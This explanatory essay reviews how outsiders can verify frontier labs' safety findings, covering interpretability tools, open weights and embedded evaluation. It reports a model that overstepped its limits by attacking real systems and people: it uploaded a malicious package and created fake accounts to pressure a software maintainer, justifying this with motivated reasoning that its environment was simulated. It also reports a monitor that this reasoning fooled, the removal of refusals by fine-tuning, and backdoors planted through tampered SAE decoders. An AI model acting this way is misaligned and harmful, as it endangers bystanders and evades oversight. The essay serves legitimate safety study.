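The researchers also used resampling, which means running the model again from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing what came before. They added signs that the systems were real just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to the upload. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as before. When the researchers stated bluntly that the host was live on the public internet, the model did not upload the package by the original route, but in 22% of reruns it still looked for a simulated way to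 upload it.

Resampling can also show how typical a single transcript is. In another of the incidents, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. When the researchers reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so anyone who had only the transcript would have overestimated the model's caution.

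Finally, they read the model's activations with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and the template lens. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA's descriptions suggested that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The lens found words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and places more trust in the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions.

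So the evidence from activations added little to the main conclusion, and outsiders with good access to the text could have reached it too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did so for a similar incident in its own tests, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software that a real person maintained and created fake accounts to pressure that person. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had the model's full chain of thought and ran the model without the filters that normally block hacking.

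When a transcript gets too long, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The AISI researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence into this summary that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, though when they asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Like Anthropic, they concluded that the model was probably engaging in motivated reasoning.

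Most outsiders could have repeated much less of this work. Of the transcripts from its own four incidents, Anthropic published only the one from Mythos 5. The table shows what someone would need in order to check each kind of evidence about that incident:

| Evidence | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| What the model did and wrote | The published transcript |
| Its judgement of single tool outputs | The transcript and access to Mythos 5 |
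| Reruns from an edited transcript | The same, without hacking filters, and the ability to edit the model's earlier turns |
| NLA and template-lens readings | Mythos 5's activations and an NLA trained for it |
| Whether similar incidents happened elsewhere | Anthropic's stored transcripts |

The filters are an obstacle to reruns. Anthropic tested the filters for Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on these exercises, and they all triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, before the model had done anything.

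Outsiders are even less able to repeat the search for similar incidents. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Outsiders have to trust this result, although it largely determines whether the Mythos 5 case looks like a rare accident or a common one.

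### Tracing a flaw to its cause in training

Anthropic also looked for the cause of the biased reasoning. Its researchers wrote 12 simulated scenarios that tended to produce it, ran each five times, and had another model score the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. They applied this test to Claude models going back to Claude 4, and to checkpoints saved partway through the training of recent ones.

They then searched the records of reinforcement learning and found mild versions of the behaviour in about 2% to 4% of training episodes. Most commonly, the model argued that breaking a rule was acceptable because the tests wouldn't check for it. In Mythos 5's training, the rate fell from 3.4% early on to 2.0% near the end, so training didn't seem to be rewarding the behaviour.

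A closer match to the incident appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, where the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was simulated. In one case, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. The website really was simulated in these episodes, and most of them came from computer-use tasks in which a flaw made the intended solution unavailable.

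The best evidence about causes came from branching the training run. Anthropic has special training tasks that a model can't complete legitimately, and the only behaviour they reward is accepting this and stopping. Starting from a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning, the researchers compared a version that trained on more of these tasks with the final Mythos 5:

| Version | Mean score for biased reasoning |
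|---|---|
| Checkpoint midway through training | about 5.2 |
| Final Mythos 5 | about 4.1 |
| Version with more of the special tasks | about 2.8 |

Anthropic had tried early versions of these tasks on Mythos 5 but left them out of the final model. It did so because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy, and because employees found the version without them more usable. The company now considers leaving them out a mistake. It still has not found a single root cause, so even complete access to the training history does not guarantee an explanation.

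Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI suspect that training favoured finishing the task, but they describe their evidence as fairly indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. To test this hypothesis as Anthropic did, they would need a checkpoint from the middle of training, the training tasks and enough computing power to continue the run. Outsiders probably had no way of knowing that the alternative version of Mythos 5 existed before Anthropic described it.

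### Running monitors on real traffic

In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that tools that translate activations into text are the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, as its interpretability team puts more effort into near-term safety. Lindsey added that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The incidents show why a lab might want monitors that don't depend on what a model writes. Anthropic tested which of its existing safeguards would have caught three of the four incidents. The hacking filters score activity as the model works, and Anthropic used probes to score the model's actions separately from the instructions. A second safeguard, the auto-mode classifier, checks each proposed action before it runs. The third is an offline monitor, in which Claude Opus 4.8 reads the transcript afterwards. These are the shares of actions or turns that they flagged:

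| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking filters | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |
| Auto-mode classifier | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | about 1% | about 50% | flagged only what the model wrote about the harm |

The offline monitor missed the worst incident because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded it that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. But without the chain of thought, the monitor would probably have missed the harm in the internal research model's transcript, which was not obvious from the actions alone. The hacking filters did well on all three transcripts, but they flag so much that Anthropic doesn't use them in security tests.

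Outsiders can build monitors that read activations and test them on Gemma, as the hospital researchers did with hidden instructions in medical records, but they can't test them on a lab's real traffic, where false alarms matter a great deal. Suppose 10 conversations in a million involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will produce about 5,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 500 will be real.

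A small test can't show whether a monitor's false-alarm rate is low enough. If the monitor wrongly flags none of 50 harmless examples, its true rate could still be as high as 6% at 95% confidence. More examples would narrow this range, but only if they resemble what people do with the model. Labs have records of this use, and they can also compare each alert with the full conversation, correct the monitor and test it again on the next day's traffic.

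### Checking a new model before release

Before a closed model comes out, outsiders can test it only if the developer invites them. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had for the first time left AISI out of a model's pre-release tests. AISI tested Mythos 5.1 later, when a warning could no longer influence the decision to release it.

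Outside testers with access still have trouble interpreting good results. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security exercises to see whether a model would attack people unconnected with the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to such a person in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to identify the exercise as a possible alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't say how much of the drop in attempted attacks comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

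A lab can investigate this more directly by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. The same experiment on Mythos 5.1 would help distinguish the two explanations, but it requires changing activations while the model runs.

Labs also use interpretability tools to look for problems that nobody has noticed in a model's text. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic used its tools to find internal features related to concealment and strategic manipulation in Mythos Preview. People who later use the model could find suspicious behaviour but could not look for those features.

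Even so, Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 showed. It had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Outside testers might have thought of one, so there is reason to involve them even if the lab's own tools are better. They would need to start early, though. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late for some of the worst risks, because companies often use a model internally long before they release it. During that time, a misaligned model could, for example, try to tamper with its successor.

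### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can test a lab's method on an open model, but they can't repeat its measurements on a closed one. For example, Anthropic found that the NLA contradicted Mythos 5 in 19% of the actions where the model described its environment as simulated. Anthropic reports a matched control for the template lens but not for this figure, so it is hard to know how often an NLA would output "real" by mistake.

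A university group could help to answer that by giving Llama 3.3 70B exercises that really are simulated, reading the activations with the released NLA, and counting how often the NLA describes the environment as real. If this happened in about 19% of cases, Anthropic's figure would mean very little. A much lower rate would make the figure more credible but would not confirm it, because the NLA for Mythos 5 is a different model and may make different mistakes.

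Anthropic's revised account of the incidents shows why independent checks matter. For more than a month, the public had only the company's first explanation, which relied on what the models wrote about themselves. Anthropic corrected it after further work, but outsiders could not have, because the transcript was not yet public.

The work on the AISI incident comes closer to an independent check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside AISI's own analysis. The two groups shared findings as they worked, so their agreement is not fully independent, but each ran its own experiments. AISI could confirm mainly the model's behaviour and written reasoning. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the NLA readings for Mythos 5.

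METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is investigating Anthropic's four incidents under an initial eight-week agreement. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic's description of the terms doesn't mention access to activations.

### Other routes to access

Fellowships mostly close the gap in tools and know-how. Published projects from the Anthropic Fellows Program, such as the improved NLA for Qwen3-8B, use open models, so anyone can repeat the work. However, it gives the public no independent evidence about Claude.

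Evaluators who work inside a lab can get much more access than outsiders. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers, whether tests can elicit this behavior, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. These questions concern the model, its training and the records of its use, so embedding evaluators could close several parts of the gap between insiders and outsiders at once. But only a few people get this access, for a limited time and within limits that OpenAI sets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research and three other assessors but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access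 that Sam Altman had promised in September.

Everyone else has to rely on what such evaluators publish. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond the exceptions it notes. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months, so four-month pilots would be only a start.

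A lab can also give outsiders partial access to a model through an interface without releasing the weights. AISI, for example, could read the full chain of thought of Anthropic and OpenAI models and run them without the filters on hacking. That was enough to study the models' behaviour thoroughly. An interface could also return activations, as Neuronpedia's does for open models, but no frontier lab appears to offer outsiders this for a closed model. A lab that provides access this way can delay or withdraw it at any time.

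Fully open models, which anyone can use without permission, close the gap between insiders and outsiders in studying training history. With the checkpoints Ai2 publishes for its Olmicro models, a researcher can run the same kind of branching experiment that Anthropic ran with Mythos 5. According to Ai2, outsiders have used its open releases to trace the origins of a model's reasoning and uncover unintended behaviour.

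The drawback is that a model with at most 2.7 billion weights almost certainly could not work on a hacking task for as long as Mythos 5, which published its malicious package after about 1,400 actions. It might still help test one of Anthropic's suspicions, that Claude tends to assume it is in a simulation because so much of its training takes place in simulations. A researcher could train copies of an Olmo model on different proportions of simulated and real tasks, then compare how readily each copy treats an unfamiliar system as fake. The result would show whether this kind of training can produce the bias, but it would not explain what Mythos 5 did.

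## Why do labs release these artifacts, and what limits them?

Ai2 is a non-profit whose staff argue for openness, which helps explain why it publishes the data and checkpoints behind its models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic depend on closed models for their business, as Axios noted in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), so they need some other reason to give away models and tools.

The most concrete reason labs give for these releases is cost. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that SAEs, unlike probes or steering vectors, can be expensive enough to train to limit what researchers outside industry attempt. When they announced the first Gemma Scope, they said that training its SAEs took about 15% as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues added that some safety problems arise only in larger models, which are also the ones outsiders can least afford to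 train SAEs for.

Anthropic gave a different reason for releasing circuit-tracer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that understanding of AI was falling far behind its capabilities, and the company hoped that more people would study models and improve the tools. Anthropic also published attribution graphs that it had not yet analysed and invited the public to help find interesting circuits. In this case, at least, a lab openly hoped for free research. Labs have also benefited from such research. For example, Gemma Scope 2 uses EleutherAI's skip transcoders.

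Safety research was only a small part of OpenAI's case for gpt-oss. In a launch statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025), Altman said that people should be able to control and modify their own AI, and that he wanted the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". Altman didn't mention China in the statement, but the three open-weight models OpenAI compared gpt-oss with in its safety tests were all Chinese, which suggests that OpenAI wanted to compete with them.

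Google DeepMind was more open about competing with other labs. Lieberum and colleagues hoped to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability research. If they succeeded, other researchers would write code for Gemma and publish results on it, which would make it more attractive to the next group.

Reputation is harder to prove as a motive. *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), published the day Gemma Scope came out, presented the suite alongside a new Gemma model as part of Google's commitment to responsible AI. One of its four authors was a product manager. Google clearly used the suite in its marketing, but this doesn't show that marketing was the reason for building it. In *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, Moller suspects Anthropic of mixing research with promotion and points to a "Try Claude" button above a post about emotion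 concepts in Claude. That is weak evidence, since companies put such buttons on all sorts of pages.

Labs may also release these tools to help them recruit, though this too is an inference. Public tools let newcomers practise and show their skills before they apply for a job, and Anthropic Fellows built several of the releases. In August 2025, Neuronpedia's post about the joint research on circuits also advertised a paid fellowship under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. But the announcements of Gemma Scope and circuit-tracer don't mention hiring.

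### Why labs keep their best weights private

When someone misuses a closed model, the developer can ban the account, tighten the filters or withdraw the model. None of this works once the weights are released, because other people have copies. Safety training doesn't solve the problem either, since anyone with the weights can undo it by training the model further.

Refusals are easy to train out of an open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave gpt-oss-120b an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, and it still did well on general benchmarks. Refusals in an open-weight model therefore restrict only people who don't try to remove them, so a developer has to consider what the model could do without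 them.

Labs also have commercial reasons to hold back. Competitors can use a released model's outputs to train their own, a practice called distillation. Mowshowitz thinks releasing gpt-oss was a huge mistake for this reason, because it gave Chinese labs a strong model's unfiltered chain of thought and clues to how OpenAI had trained it. Access to the chain of thought also makes gpt-oss valuable for safety research, but any open release that gives researchers this access gives it to competitors too.

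Mowshowitz predicted that gpt-oss would narrow the gap between Chinese and American models. Chinese models were about three months behind in December 2026, which fits the prediction, but Chinese labs had many other ways to improve, so the small gap is not good evidence that gpt-oss helped them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

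The researchers measured the results against OpenAI's own threshold for "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below the threshold in both areas, so the researchers used it as a reference point. For biology, they also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download.

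| Tests | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Level or slightly ahead on three, clearly ahead on one |
| Biology, four tests from the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hacking | Never better | Not compared |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered models did not reach the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available. Their results contributed to the decision to go ahead.

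The comparison with other open models probably overstates the added risk, because the researchers did not give those models the same harmful training, and an attacker could have improved them too. But the study may underestimate what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. The training sets were fairly small, the supporting software was simple, and most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The researchers also did not try adding back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

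The filter seems to have had little effect. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After the researchers removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as they would have expected without the filter.

Three outside reviewers commented on the method. One, METR (2025), describes its review as intentionally narrow. OpenAI had asked for changes it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR made 17 suggestions. By OpenAI's count, the three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. The reviewers improved the tests, but METR's review wasn't an endorsement of the release.

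The reactions to the testing that Mowshowitz collected were mostly favourable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, praised the company for fine-tuning the model and for publishing which advice it had rejected. David Manheim, who generally opposes releasing the weights of frontier models, thought OpenAI had been as responsible as possible but called this "a very low bar". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a 25% chance that people would later judge the model to have been above the High threshold for biology, but he expected the release to make the world safer overall.

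Mowshowitz warns that comparing new models to existing ones can let risk rise without limit, because every developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the best one available. Ten releases that each add 2 points to the score on a test of dangerous knowledge add 20 points in total, though no single increase looks large. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and say developers should also consider a model's absolute risk. A fixed threshold stops this rise only if the tests detect when a model crosses it.

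### The dispute over open weights in 2026

This became a political argument in July 2026, after the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model nearly as capable as the best American ones. US officials considered measures against Chinese models, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

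The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them. But they argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that more people can find and fix faults when a model is open to inspection. They also want defenders against cyberattacks to have models as capable as the attackers'. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, days after Axios published *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

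Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia benefits when many organisations train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Artzi, an academic, also counts academics among the interested parties because their research relies heavily on open models. Axios notes that closed labs, in turn, benefit from closer scrutiny of open models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

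Anthropic did not sign. In a post on 27 July, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are not the likely misusers. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and accepts that this would require China's cooperation.

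Amodei disagrees with the letter mainly about who benefits from wide access. In biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly produce a dangerous virus, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute. If so, giving everyone the same model would help attackers more than defenders. The argument is weaker for software, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses, but only if they do so before attackers strike.

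Anthropic could presumably release an early Claude model under Amodei's standard, since far stronger open-weight models now exist, but it has not done so. Misuse risk alone doesn't seem to explain this. Protecting trade secrets is another plausible reason, though this is only an inference.

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, which had just released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, proposes that developers widen access in stages. A developer could begin with a monitored interface, hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted defenders, and open the model further only when the evidence supported it. The decision would depend on the world's defences as well as on the model, so a model that is too risky today might be safe to release later.

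Thinking Machines Lab ran its own safety tests on Inkling, gave four outside organisations early access, and used fine-tuning to try to bring out the worst the model could do. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. Like part of OpenAI's case for gpt-oss, this conclusion depends on a comparison with models already available, so it too could allow risk to rise gradually from one release to the next.

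Staged release could let safety researchers start work before the general public gets the weights. But hosted fine-tuning and an ordinary interface don't show activations. Unless the early stages include some way to read and change activations, interpretability researchers would have to wait for the final stage.

Lambert, who helped build Olmo, goes much further and wants developers to publish data and code as well. In an interview with Turing Post, he called open models "the engine for the next ten years of AI research", but conceded that using them is very different from using the best closed coding agents. His case is about what researchers can learn and build, so it doesn't require open models to be the strongest. He and Amodei may not disagree about models the size of Olmo, but they would disagree about a model near the frontier, where someone has to decide how much evidence of safety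 is enough.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, takes a neutral position on open weights. It argues that if closed models turn out to be safe and open ones dangerous, the closed models' lead of about six months would leave time to prepare. Raschka's December comparison puts the lead at only about half that.

### Can the tools themselves do harm?

Weights are the more obvious danger, but interpretability tools could also help attackers. McDougall and colleagues list refusal mechanisms and jailbreaks among the things people can study with Gemma Scope 2. Someone who knows which latents take part in a refusal could try to strengthen them or switch them off.

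There is some evidence for the second use. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon et al., 2026) cites research in which steering with seemingly harmless directions, including some from SAEs, weakened models' safeguards. However, an attacker who can steer an open model already has its weights, and could remove its refusals by fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The tools may let the attacker do this with less time, computing or skill, but they don't provide a fundamentally new ability. Researchers could estimate the added risk by comparing how much time and computing the same attack takes with and without a published SAE.

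For closed models the direct risk is smaller still, because a dictionary for Gemma doesn't reveal Claude's activations. A lab might worry that publishing a monitoring method would help people evade it. Anthropic has published natural language autoencoders even though its own monitors use tools that turn activations into text, so it apparently considers this risk acceptable.

Ahlers and colleagues at Humboldt University in Berlin demonstrated a different danger, this one to the researchers who use the tools. Someone could publish an SAE that secretly changes a model's behaviour. The attack changes only the SAE's decoder.

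Suppose a latent has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and is active at 5, so the decoder returns (3, 4). If an attacker changes the direction to (0.8, 0.6), the latent is still active at 5, but the decoder returns (4, 3). A researcher who looks at the latents for that activation sees nothing unusual, even though the model's later layers receive a different vector.

To plant a behaviour this way, the researchers asked an unmodified model to include a harmless extra line in its programs, and saved the answers. Then they inserted the SAE into the model and trained the SAE's decoder until the model produced such answers without the request. The method had high success rates on Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, though results varied by model and layer. In another version, the model added the line only when the prompt contained a cue, such as a particular year. Some standard measures of SAE quality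 changed relatively little, so a tampered SAE could pass the usual checks.

A real attacker would choose a harmful line of code. The attack affects only people who feed the SAE's output back into the model, as some steering methods do, not those who only read the latents. Users at risk can compare the model's answers with and without the SAE, but this could miss a behaviour that appears only after a cue. They can also check that a file is identical to the publisher's original, which protects against altered copies but not a dishonest publisher. The publisher's honesty matters because most of the releases hosted on Neuronpedia come from people outside the three labs.

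### Who keeps the tools working?

Outsiders can study any open-weight model, but the labs largely decide which ones have good tools. Google DeepMind's interpretability suites apparently stop at Gemma 3, and OpenAI released gpt-oss without any sparse autoencoders. Even circuit-tracer, an Anthropic project, relied on Google DeepMind's transcoders for its first Gemma graphs.

Labs may also stop supporting a tool the day they release it. The README for the Jacobian lens (J-lens) code describes it as a reference implementation, "Not maintained and not accepting contributions". If a new model stores its layers differently or an update to another program breaks the code, users have to fix it themselves. This is a modest problem for the J-lens because the method is short, about 100 prompts are enough for a usable lens according to the README, and outsiders had reimplemented and improved it within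 months.

The licences make this kind of work possible. Apache 2.0, MIT and CC-BY-4.0 all allow people to modify and redistribute a release as long as they keep the required notices or give credit. The terms below come mostly from a list in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*:

| Release | Terms |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Jacobian lens code and test prompts | Apache 2.0 |
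| Michael Hanna's transcoders for Qwen3 | MIT |
| Cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Used in that study with the author's permission |

The last row shows that some public downloads don't come with permission to build on them. A tool's licence also doesn't cover the model it was made for. For example, anyone may redistribute Gemma Scope 2 with credit, but Gemma 3 is under Google's custom terms.

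Independent hosts reduce the dependence further. Neuronpedia added gpt-oss-20b in November 2025, three months after OpenAI released it. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, had already published the site's code and 4 terabytes of its datasets, so another group could run a copy if the site closed. This offers some protection if Neuronpedia loses its funding, part of which comes from Anthropic.

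Nobody can recall released weights, which makes releasing them risky but also protects researchers from losing access. In summer 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios, and anyone in the middle of an experiment on them had to stop. A researcher with a downloaded copy of Gemma 2 and its SAEs can repeat a 2024 experiment exactly, even if Google stops supporting them.

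Licences and hosts can keep an existing tool available, but they don't provide the resources to make a new one. Volunteers can fit a J-lens for a new model, but few could afford to make an equivalent of Gemma Scope for Gemma 4. Volunteers are more likely to train SAEs for a few layers than to produce a full suite.
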